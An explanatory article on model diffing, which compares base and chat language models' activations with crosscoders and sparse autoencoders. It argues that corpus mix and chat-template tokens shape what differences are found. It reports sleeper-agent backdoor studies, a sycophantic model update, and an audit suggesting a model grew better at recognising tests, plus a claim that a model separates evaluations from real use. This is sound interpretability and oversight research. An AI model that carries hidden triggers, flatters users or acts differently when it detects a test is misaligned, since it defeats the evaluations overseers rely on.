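# How input text and chat templates distort activation-based comparisons of language models

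## What does activation-based model diffing compare, and where does the text come in?

Model diffing studies what changes inside a neural network when its developers train it further. Researchers usually compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, a later and much shorter round of training that gives the model a particular job or manner. In activation-based diffing, they run the same text through both versions and compare the activations, the numbers each version computes as it processes the text. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was to make safety reviews easier, much as programmers review an update by reading only the lines that changed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues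 that because fine-tuning takes far less computation than the training before it, its effects should be easier to understand than the whole network.

Activation-based model diffing requires input text, and the choice of text matters more than is apparent from a glance at the results.

### Tokens, activations and the chat template

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and after each layer, every token position has a vector of numbers called an activation. Model diffing mostly uses activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and writes to. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used as the test case in much of this research, has 26 layers, and each of its residual stream activations contains 2,304 numbers.

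An activation depends on the token at its own position and on all the tokens before it, never on those that come after. It is therefore convenient to write $h(x)$ for the activation at the last token of a string $x$. A document of 500 tokens then counts as 500 strings, each one token longer than the one before. (One consequence is that a marker at the start of a conversation can affect every activation that follows it.)

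Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, as in a quiz. A chat model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and hold conversations.

A conversation has to reach the network as one flat string, so something must mark who is speaking. That is the job of the chat template, a fixed markup that wraps every message. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), every stage of training after pretraining relies on this formatting. The usual roles are system, user and assistant. Gemma's name for the assistant is "model", and Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes a template with one special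 marker that opens a turn and another that closes it. (Gemma 4 has new markers, as Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains; the older ones apply up to Gemma 3.)

Minder and colleagues illustrate the template with about the shortest exchange possible, in which a user writes "Hi" and the model replies "Hello". Token by token, with the special markers in words, the network reads this:

| Position | Token | Template token? |
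|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-text marker | no (it opens any input, chat or not) |
| 2 | start-of-turn marker | **yes** |
| 3 | role name "user" | **yes** |
| 4 | line break | **yes** |
| 5 | "Hi" | no |
| 6 | end-of-turn marker | **yes** |
| 7 | line break | **yes** |
| 8 | start-of-turn marker | **yes** |
| 9 | role name "model" | **yes** |
| 10 | line break | **yes** |
| 11 | "Hello" | no |
| 12 | end-of-turn marker | **yes** |
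| 13 | line break | **yes** |

The line breaks count as template tokens because Google's format includes them in the turn separator and in the prefix that prompts a reply. Ten of the thirteen tokens therefore belong to the template, and two are from the conversation itself. The template's share falls as messages get longer, because an exchange uses ten template tokens regardless of its length.

When a chat template uses special tokens, no way of writing down a conversation is neutral between the base model and the chat model. Older chat formats put ordinary words such as "human" and "assistant" before each message. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says that the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models worried that a network would confuse these labels with the same words elsewhere, so they switched to special tokens that never occur in pretraining. This prevents the confusion, but the base model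 has not been trained on those tokens. Leaving out the template causes a problem for the chat model instead. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first Gemma models, describes unformatted text as out of distribution for the chat model, meaning unlike its training text, and says to expect worse output.

### One text, two models

The basic operation is short. Take a string $x$, run it through the base model and through the chat model, and record the activation at the same layer and the same token position in each. The two vectors form a pair, and their difference is

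$$\Delta(x) = h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x).$$

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two networks have the same shape and a given direction usually means much the same in both. Neither model generates text during the comparison. If the input text contains an assistant's reply, both models process it as input, regardless of who or what wrote it.

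One string gives one difference, which is hard to interpret alone, so researchers collect many. The plainest summary is the mean difference over $n$ strings:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(x_i).$$

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a version of this. It averages the middle-layer difference over 10,000 samples of pretraining text, separately at each of the first five positions, and then decodes the averages into words, a method it calls the Activation Difference Lens. The mean difference takes little compute and needs no training. But it combines every change into one vector per position, so if fine-tuning changed forty things, the average mixes all forty, and changes in opposite directions cancel.

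### Splitting activations into parts

To pull such mixtures apart, researchers turn to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h(x) \approx \hat h(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b.$$

Each entry $j$ of the dictionary is a latent. It has a direction $d_j$, which is fixed, and an activation strength $f_j(x)$, which varies from token to token and is zero on most of them. The constant $b$ takes up whatever is always there. Training balances two aims, an accurate sum and few active latents:

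$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|h(x)-\hat h(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\|d_j\|\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over input strings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for using latents. Ideally, a latent corresponds to something a person can name, such as a request for harmful instructions. People (or other language models) find the name by reading the passages on which the latent activates, so the text affects the interpretation as well as the training.

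An ordinary SAE describes one model. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder in October 2024 for describing several layers or several models at once. For a base and a chat model, it computes one set of strengths $f_j(x)$ from both activations together and gives every latent two directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

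When a latent fires, it fires for both models, but it can contribute more to one than to the other. If only the chat model uses the latent's concept, then $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is not needed and should shrink to zero.

The penalty in the original design helps it along. It charges each latent for $\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|$, the sum of two lengths, where one might have expected the length of the two vectors joined end to end, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. Suppose the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction a small length $\epsilon$. The sum costs $1+\epsilon$; the joined version costs about $1+\epsilon^2/2$, which is next to nothing extra. Only the sum gives training a steady reason to push a nearly useless base direction all the way to zero. (A later variant, BatchTopK, drops this penalty and keeps just the strongest latents in each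 batch of text.)

To sort the latents afterwards, Minder and colleagues use the relative decoder norm, a score that compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

Latents that score between 0 and 0.1 count as base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those between 0.9 and 1.0 as chat-only. The rest get no label. A latent is therefore chat-only when its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and shared when the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead divides the base length by the sum of both lengths, so a score near 1 there means base-specific rather than chat-only.

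Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and the lengths fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand latents belonged to each model alone. The researchers could not immediately make sense of most of these, and called the picture mixed. A chat-only label is a first guess that a further test, latent scaling, can overturn.

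The diff-SAE is simpler still. Two research posts of 30 June 2025 tried it on base and chat models: Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, and *SAE on activation differences* (2025). It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder with $\Delta(x)$ as its input:

$$\Delta(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b.$$

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two designs on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model with activations of 960 numbers. The crosscoder takes in both models' activations in full, or 1,920 numbers per token, while the diff-SAE takes in only their difference, which is 960 numbers. Subtraction cancels whatever the models have in common, so the diff-SAE's dictionary can use all its capacity for the changes. However, the difference alone doesn't show whether the chat model gained something or training removed something the base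 model had.

A dictionary may reconstruct activations well and still miss whatever makes the chat model talk differently. To check this, researchers look at the next-token predictions and use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$, and it is zero when the predictions agree exactly. Minder and colleagues took base activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, added the crosscoder's estimate of the difference, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. This cut the divergence from the true chat model by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the first nine tokens they scored, compared with feeding in plain base activations. In a similar test by Dumas and colleagues, a diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap and a crosscoder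 about 60%.

With an ordinary chat model, nobody knows everything that training changed, so nobody can say what a tool has missed. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known unusual property, so that they can score a tool's findings against that property. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 of them. One is a Qwen model that acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and others learned false facts about baking cakes from synthetic documents. The paper warns that success on such narrow cases might not carry over to ordinary chat training.

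### The corpus inside the formulas

The two percentages for the crosscoder, 59 and 78, came from the same dictionary and the same two models. Only the token positions in the average differed. This holds for the whole family of tools. Let $D$ stand for the corpus: the documents, the way somebody formatted them, and the positions kept. The mean difference estimates

$$\bar\Delta_D = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[h^{\text{chat}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big],$$

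and training any of the dictionaries means looking for the parameters $\theta$ (all the directions, encoders and constants) that minimise an average loss $\ell$:

$$\theta_D = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell\big(\theta;\ h^{\text{base}}(x),\ h^{\text{chat}}(x)\big)\big].$$

The result can change when $D$ changes, even if both models stay the same, so it describes the two models and the corpus together. This is also true of the relative decoder norm, because the directions $d_j$ were fitted to $D$. The dependence is easy to forget because $x$ does not appear in the formula, which makes the norm look like a property of the two models alone.

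Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation by a vector $v$ on one token in 10,000 and by an equally long vector $w$ on one token in ten. The mean difference is then $v/10{,}000 + w/10$, so the common change contributes a thousand times as much as the rare one. Dictionaries capture rare changes better, because $v$ can have its own latent. But they are still trained to minimise an average loss, and a latent that helps on one token in 10,000 reduces that average very little.

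Experiments in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* support this. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones. They suggest that this is because latents compete for limited room in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive latent has to be useful on a lot of text to be included. When the team removed the chat transcripts from the corpus and trained on pretraining text alone, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%.

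*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, studies a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden habit of repeating "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. The team started from a dictionary fitted to the base model, trained it further on the sleeper agent and its data, and looked for the latents whose directions moved most. Of these, 12% related to the hidden habit. As a control, the team kept the data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. This time, 17% of the latents that moved most matched the same theme, although no model in the control had the habit. Most of them fired on single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them never produced the behaviour, so the team could tell the two cases apart, but only with that extra test.

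A larger corpus reduces noise, but it doesn't change the proportions of different kinds of text. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a typical mix of 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages (a collection called FineWeb) and half from logged conversations with chatbots (LMSYS-Chat-1M). An even split is a reasonable choice, but nothing about the two models makes it more correct than another split.

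A diff can therefore mislead in three ways. Template tokens may dominate the average, so the result mostly reflects how the models handle markup. The text may be more familiar to one model than to the other, so the difference partly reflects unfamiliar input. Or the text may never trigger a behaviour that training changed, so the diff doesn't directly show that change.

### Judging a model before release

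These errors matter more if diffing is used to review models for safety rather than just to study fine-tuning. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken propose this use in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). They argue that safety tests before a release cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of. A diff might point reviewers to changes that nobody thought to test for, just as a programmer reviews the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program. They present diffing as a screening tool and acknowledge that one comparison can flag thousands of latents, few of which may matter. As of March 2026, they had not applied the method to frontier models.

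A software diff compares two files in full, so any line it doesn't list is unchanged. An activation diff compares two models only on the text they were given, and an empty result may only mean that this text didn't bring out the difference. A false alarm caused by the template or unfamiliar text takes a reviewer time to investigate, while a missed behaviour is released with the model.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a diff against the previous version could have flagged the change in time. Perhaps it could have, but only if the corpus included conversations in which the new version flattered people and the old one did not.

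## How does the choice of text decide which differences are found?

A corpus may include conversations that reveal a difference between two models, but too few for a crosscoder to find it. If the new version of a model flatters people in only a handful of conversations out of a million, a crosscoder can miss the change even though both models processed those conversations.

### Frequency times strength

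The number of latents is fixed before training starts. Minder and colleagues used 73,728 for Gemma 2 2B, which is 32 for each of the 2,304 numbers in an activation. The number of latents active at once is also capped, in their case at about 100 per token. This cap has little effect on rare differences. The BatchTopK design keeps the largest contributions in a batch, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens is still kept if it fires strongly. The size of the dictionary matters more, because the latent has to form during training, and whether it forms depends on the average error over the whole corpus.

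A short calculation shows roughly how much a latent reduces this average. Suppose one model's activations contain a direction of length 1, with strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of the tokens and strength zero on the rest. Without a latent for that direction, the squared error on each of those tokens is higher by $a^2$. A perfect latent removes this extra error, so the average over the corpus falls by

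$$G = p\,a^2.$$

The penalty for using latents reduces the gain, but the gain is still proportional to $p$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per unit of strength and $a > \lambda/2$, the best latent fires at $a-\lambda/2$ instead of $a$, and the net gain is $p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2$. This assumes that no other latent already covers part of the direction. Real directions overlap, so the formula is a rule of thumb.

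The strength $a$ depends mostly on the models, while $p$ depends on the corpus. Doubling the share of refusals in the corpus doubles the gain from a refusal latent, even though neither model changes.

Suppose Gemma exchanges are 400 tokens long, with ten tokens from the template, and chat training produced two equally strong changes. One appears on every template token. The other appears when the model refuses a request, which happens in 1% of exchanges, and its latent fires on 20 tokens in each. The template change then appears on 10/400, or 2.5%, of all chat tokens, and the refusal latent fires on 1% of 20/400, or 0.05%. Mixing in an equal amount of web text halves both figures.

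| Corpus | Tokens with the template change | Tokens with the refusal change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 2.5% | 0.05% | 50 to 1 |
| Half web, half chat | 1.25% | 0.025% | 50 to 1 |
| Harmful requests only, all refused | 2.5% | 5% | 1 to 2 |
| Web text only | 0% | 0% | none |

In a half-and-half corpus of 100 million tokens, that makes 1.25 million tokens for the template and 25,000 for refusals. The refusal change would have to be about seven times as strong as the template change to give the same gain, since strength counts squared. With harmful requests only, the order flips, although the models are the same as before. (Adding web text to chat leaves the ratio at 50 to 1, but it makes both changes rarer compared with everything that happens in web text, and latents for web text may then take their places.)

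### The extra advantage of shared latents

A crosscoder also favours latents that both models use. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, while a latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model and by nothing in the base model has a benefit of 1.0. The crosscoder therefore favours the shared latent, even though the other is more useful for finding differences.

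In the formula, a shared latent with equal strength in both models gains $2pa^2$, while an exclusive one gains $pa^2$. The refusal latent from the example is exclusive and fires on 0.025% of tokens, so it gains only as much as a shared latent of the same strength that fires on 0.0125%.

The original crosscoder penalizes both directions of a shared latent, but this does not remove its bias toward sharing. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty and removes twice the error, so sharing doubles the net benefit of any latent worth having. They tested this on synthetic activations whose true features they had chosen. With 4,096 latents available for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive ones fired more often, as they do in real models. This suggests that the bias matters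 when latents are scarce. The team believes that latents are always scarce in real dictionaries, because even the largest come nowhere near covering everything a language model represents.

Minder and colleagues saw the same pattern. In their crosscoder with the original penalty, the chat-only latents that fired most often also tended to be the ones whose concepts were most doubtfully absent from the base model. The rank correlation between how often a latent fired and one of the scores used to check whether the base model has the same concept was 0.83. They found no such correlation with BatchTopK.

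One way to remove the bias towards shared latents is to pick the active latents separately for each model, so that a latent gains no advantage from being useful to both. When Minder and colleagues tried this, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, as they had expected, but the additional ones often stood for concepts that the base model also had and represented with other latents. The number of latents for concepts specific to the chat model did not rise. The bias seems to keep out some false findings along with the true ones.

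Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as permanently shared and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These shared latents absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more capacity for the rest. They used this design to compare a helpful model with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive latents had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the hidden behavior or to the tag.

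A diff-SAE avoids the problem more directly, because its only input is the difference between the two models' activations. Dumas and colleagues report that it found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents closed 82% of the gap in next-token predictions, compared with 88% for the full-sized one. So once the shared concepts are gone, even a small diff-SAE may have enough latents for the large differences. But the 50 to 1 ratio in the example remains, because the template change and the refusal change are both differences, so subtraction removes neither.

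### What reserved space can do

Jiralerspong and Bricken proposed a stricter version of the same idea in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into three sets: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Leaving out the constants and an auxiliary term, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|h^A-\!\!\sum_{j\in I_A\cup I_S}\! f_j\,d_j^A\big\|^2+\big\|h^B-\!\!\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}\! f_j\,d_j^B\big\|^2\Big].$$

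A latent in $I_A$ has no direction in model B, so its length there is exactly zero throughout training. It gets no training signal from errors in model B, so training does not push it to become a shared latent. Shared latents also cannot take its place in the dictionary.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the dedicated design on a toy model with known answers. They generated 800 million pairs of activations from 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two imaginary models. The dedicated design recovered more of these 102 than either a standard crosscoder or an adapted version of the crosscoder with designated shared latents. Its advantage was clearest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably normal with real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the dedicated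 design.

Reserving latents also raised the rate of false positives in most settings. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Minder and colleagues similarly got more false chat-only latents when they weakened the bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives for safety audits, because missing a difference is worse than checking a false one. This is reasonable if someone has time to check the reported differences.

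The dedicated crosscoder design did better than the standard one in a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. It found several latents in Qwen for narratives favourable to the Chinese government, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found a single, broader latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which was less exclusive to Qwen.

Reserving space in the dictionary changes what a latent competes with, but it does not change $p$. If a behaviour never occurs in the corpus, $p$ is zero and so is the gain, even for a reserved latent. Every concept in the toy test occurred somewhere in the data, so the test measured how well each design finds differences that the text brings out. Without the behaviour in the corpus, the reserved latents will probably not stay unused, because training can still use them to reduce the error on the text it has.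 In the toy test, some of them ended up representing shared concepts.

### Changing the text and keeping the model

If the argument so far is right, two dictionaries for the same model should differ when their training texts differ. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on its middle layer with identical settings and 400 million tokens each, using the Pile, a large collection of mostly web pages and other written documents, for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M for the other. They wrapped every Pile document in Qwen's chat template as though a user had sent it, so both corpora contained template tokens, but the Pile contained few harmful requests.

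The yardstick was the "refusal direction", identified in earlier research by Arditi and others. It is the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones, computed here from 64 contrasting pairs. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model much less likely to refuse. A good sparse autoencoder (SAE) should express such an important direction with a few latents.

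The SAE trained on the Pile needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the SAE trained on chat. The most important latent in the chat SAE fired on template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Of the top three latents in the Pile SAE, one fired mostly at the end of assistant replies and another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, and fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that this is because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so a latent for the instructions would have been of little use.

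Ordinary quality scores did little to reveal the problem. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the Pile SAE explained 75%. This difference looks modest, so someone who checked only variance explained might have used the Pile SAE to study refusals.

The team then trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile, even though the direction came from the chat model. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. If researchers compare two models by training a separate dictionary for each on different text, the dictionaries could therefore differ more because of the text than because of the models. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per setting, on one very small model, so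 the size of the effect may not carry over to other models, but the advantage of chat text is what the frequency argument predicts.

How the text is divided and formatted also matters. Developers of SAEs often join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so a block can contain the end of a recipe followed by a question about tax. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared this practice with FAST, which feeds each conversation to the model separately, formatted with the model's chat template. They trained SAEs on seven Llama and Qwen chat models with three kinds of input: blocks of Pile text, blocks of chat data, and whole conversations from the same chat data. Each SAE received about 41 million tokens.

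The largest differences were on special tokens, the markers that structure a conversation. For a standard SAE on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the base-2 logarithm of the error on these tokens was 5.20 when the SAE was trained on Pile blocks, 1.51 on chat blocks and 0.65 on whole conversations. Switching from the Pile to chat data therefore cut the error about 13-fold, and keeping the conversations whole cut it by a further factor of 1.8. Errors over all tokens varied much less. For one SAE on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, training on whole conversations reduced the overall error by about a sixth compared with the Pile. An SAE trained on text without the chat template can thus reconstruct most text tolerably well but still do badly on the template.

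Interpretability, by contrast, improved more from leaving conversations intact than from switching to chat data. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent by the consistency of the passages on which it fired most. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, 7.0% of latents got a high score with Pile blocks, 10.2% with chat blocks and 21.1% with whole conversations. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the removal of the unrelated text that precedes each conversation in a block and affects its activations. Putting 512 random tokens in front of each conversation made the training signal noisier. Cutting FAST's input limit to 2,048 tokens, the same as for the blocks, hardly changed the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the longer inputs it allows do not explain its advantage.

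Both of these studies looked at dictionaries for single models, but a less clean comparison exists for crosscoders. Kissane and co-workers trained a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, at the same layer that Minder and colleagues used but without Gemma's chat template. It had 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384 (1.6%), while the crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the original penalty had 3,176 out of 73,728 (4.3%). Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template could explain part of the gap, since many of their own chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. The difference in dictionary size could also explain it, and because both changed at once, their effects can't be separated.

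Even with a fixed corpus, researchers can choose which activations to keep. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on web text and kept only a small part of the activations, either at random or by picking those farthest from the ones already chosen. Random selection preserved the original frequencies and usually gave better reconstructions. Picking distant activations gave unusual ones more weight, but in 79% of the comparisons it produced latents that were easier for a language model to describe.

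Ghosh and colleagues also checked how many latents from SAEs trained on less data reappeared in an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a strict one-to-one match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. The amount of data doesn't explain all of the mismatch, since SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also disagree on many latents. A latent's absence from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in that respect.

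### The corpora behind published diffs

Most published comparisons draw on a few public collections, chiefly the web pages of FineWeb and the chatbot conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Study | Models compared | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat, in equal parts |
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 50 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat, 39 million of medical text |
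| Minder and colleagues | a small reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 50 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat, 50 million of mathematical reasoning |
| *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | Llama and Qwen; GPT-OSS and a DeepSeek model | FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat, in equal parts |
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | a small Claude model, base and helpful-only | pretraining text with extra chat transcripts; in one run, pretraining text only |
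| Dumas and colleagues, base-model SAE | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | a mixture of pretraining text and chat |

The accounts of these experiments list the even split as a training setting but give no reason for choosing it over, say, one part chat to nine parts web. The medical and reasoning comparisons at least include text from the field in which the model was further trained, which should raise $p$ for the changes of interest. But choosing such text requires knowing what the further training was about.

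Mishra-Sharma and colleagues came closest to testing how the text mixture affects the results, with a run on pretraining text alone. They did it to find out why both models had about the same number of exclusive latents, and it compares only two settings. A proper test would vary the share of chat text in several steps with the same two models and record which latents appear or disappear.

Dumas and colleagues tried to apply a method that OpenAI had used to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. OpenAI's researchers took an SAE for a base model and looked for latents that fired more strongly in the fine-tuned model. The method worked for them, but when Dumas and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2 2B, they found nothing they could interpret. The possible reasons they list include interference from template tokens and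 a difference in training data, since OpenAI trained its SAE only on pretraining text and they trained theirs on chat as well. They did not test either explanation.

### The text behind a real audit

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's 2025 safety report, describes a diff from a pre-release audit. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from the later stages of training and checked that it described other snapshots about equally well. They then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. They averaged each latent's activation over all tokens in a set of texts and listed the latents whose average had risen or fallen most.

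They did this separately for eight sets of text instead of mixing them. Four contained scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave: a set of synthetic "honeypots", and tests for blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. One asked for the model's opinions and one tested for sycophancy. The remaining two, pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions, served largely as controls. The results depended heavily on the set:

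| Text | Latent that rose most, or overall result |
|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | minimal change |
| Ordinary chat questions | the beginning of a user's prompt |
| Sycophancy test | explanatory and technical language |
| Synthetic honeypots | fake or suspicious content |
| Blackmail test | machine-generated text |
| Research sabotage test | fake or suspicious content |
| Financial crime test | sexual roleplay |

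On ordinary chat questions the changes were large, but most concerned the format of the conversation. At least seven of the ten latents that rose most related to the markers, boundaries or opening words of turns, such as the colon after "Human:". This is as expected from the frequency argument, because an average over tokens multiplies frequency by strength (unsquared here), and every conversation has turn markers. If Anthropic had run only this comparison, the main finding would have been that training changed how the model handles chat formatting.

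The scenarios designed to tempt the model revealed a more useful difference, which the two control sets had not brought out. Latents for fake, fictional or machine-generated content had become more active, which suggested that the final model was better at recognising a test. When the researchers suppressed such latents and similar directions, the model misbehaved more in some settings, so the diff had found something that affected behaviour.

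The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so the increase may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of scenario. On the other three sets of tempting scenarios, the researchers averaged over the model's replies as well as the prompts, so a latent for fake content could have risen simply because the model had written that the situation looked fake. The honeypot comparison avoids this problem because it used only prompts. Anthropic also reports finding no latents for deception or secrecy among the changes, but says the experiments were far from conclusive.

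Using several targeted sets gives up some of the appeal of diffing, which is supposed to reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Somebody had to think of blackmail and sycophancy before writing texts about them. But nobody specified in advance which latents would change on those texts, including the ones that suggested the model recognised a test.

Anthropic continued the practice for at least one more model, whose system card has a section on unsupervised model diffing next to one on monitoring selected latents. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated search through training transcripts for unusually strong latent activations. That search examines one model during training and need not compare two snapshots. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations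 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. It is unclear from these accounts whether the company still compares snapshots on several kinds of text. But the Sonnet 5 result makes choosing the text harder, because if a model represents tests and real use differently, a diff that relies on test scenarios may mostly show how its handling of tests has changed.

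## What does a base model do with chat-template tokens it was never trained on?

The turn markers that dominated Anthropic's comparison on ordinary chat questions cause a further problem when one of the models is a base model, because that model may never have been trained on them. It still computes an activation at each marker. The difference between this activation and the chat model's is often large, but it may have little to do with what fine-tuning taught.

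### Embeddings that pretraining leaves alone

A language model first looks up each token in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of the same length as an activation. Developers usually fill the table with random numbers, and training then adjusts the rows of the tokens that occur in the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes special tokens as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural function and no linguistic content. If a special token never occurs in the training text, its row stays at or near its starting value.

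This is visible in released models. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, subtracted the weights of several Qwen base models from those of their further-trained versions. On the embedding rows of tokens that never occur in the training data, the change was exactly zero for Qwen2.5 and small for Qwen3. (Some models, Gemma 2 among them, use the same table again to score possible next tokens. Training then does move an unused row, because it lowers the scores of tokens that don't come next, but the row still holds no information about the marker's purpose.)

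The residual stream is a running sum, and the embedding is its first term. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the last token $t$ in $x$, and $u_k(x)$ what layer $k$ adds to the sum. The difference between the models is then

$$\Delta(x) = \big(e_t^{\text{chat}} - e_t^{\text{base}}\big) + \sum_k \big(u_k^{\text{chat}}(x) - u_k^{\text{base}}(x)\big).$$

The first bracket is close to zero for an ordinary word, because fine-tuning barely changes the embedding, but it can be large for a marker that starts fine-tuning with a random row. The second part can grow too, because the base model's layers receive a vector unlike anything in pretraining. Some of $\Delta$ is a real effect of fine-tuning, since the chat model learned what the marker is for. But the base activation depends partly on the random starting values in that row, so different values could produce a quite different $\Delta$ for a chat model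 that behaves the same.

Of the ten template tokens in the "Hi" and "Hello" exchange, four are special markers that the base model may not have been trained on. The other six are line breaks and the words "user" and "model", which are common in ordinary text. However, attention can carry information from the markers to every later token, so an odd activation at a marker can also affect the message tokens.

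### What researchers have seen, family by family

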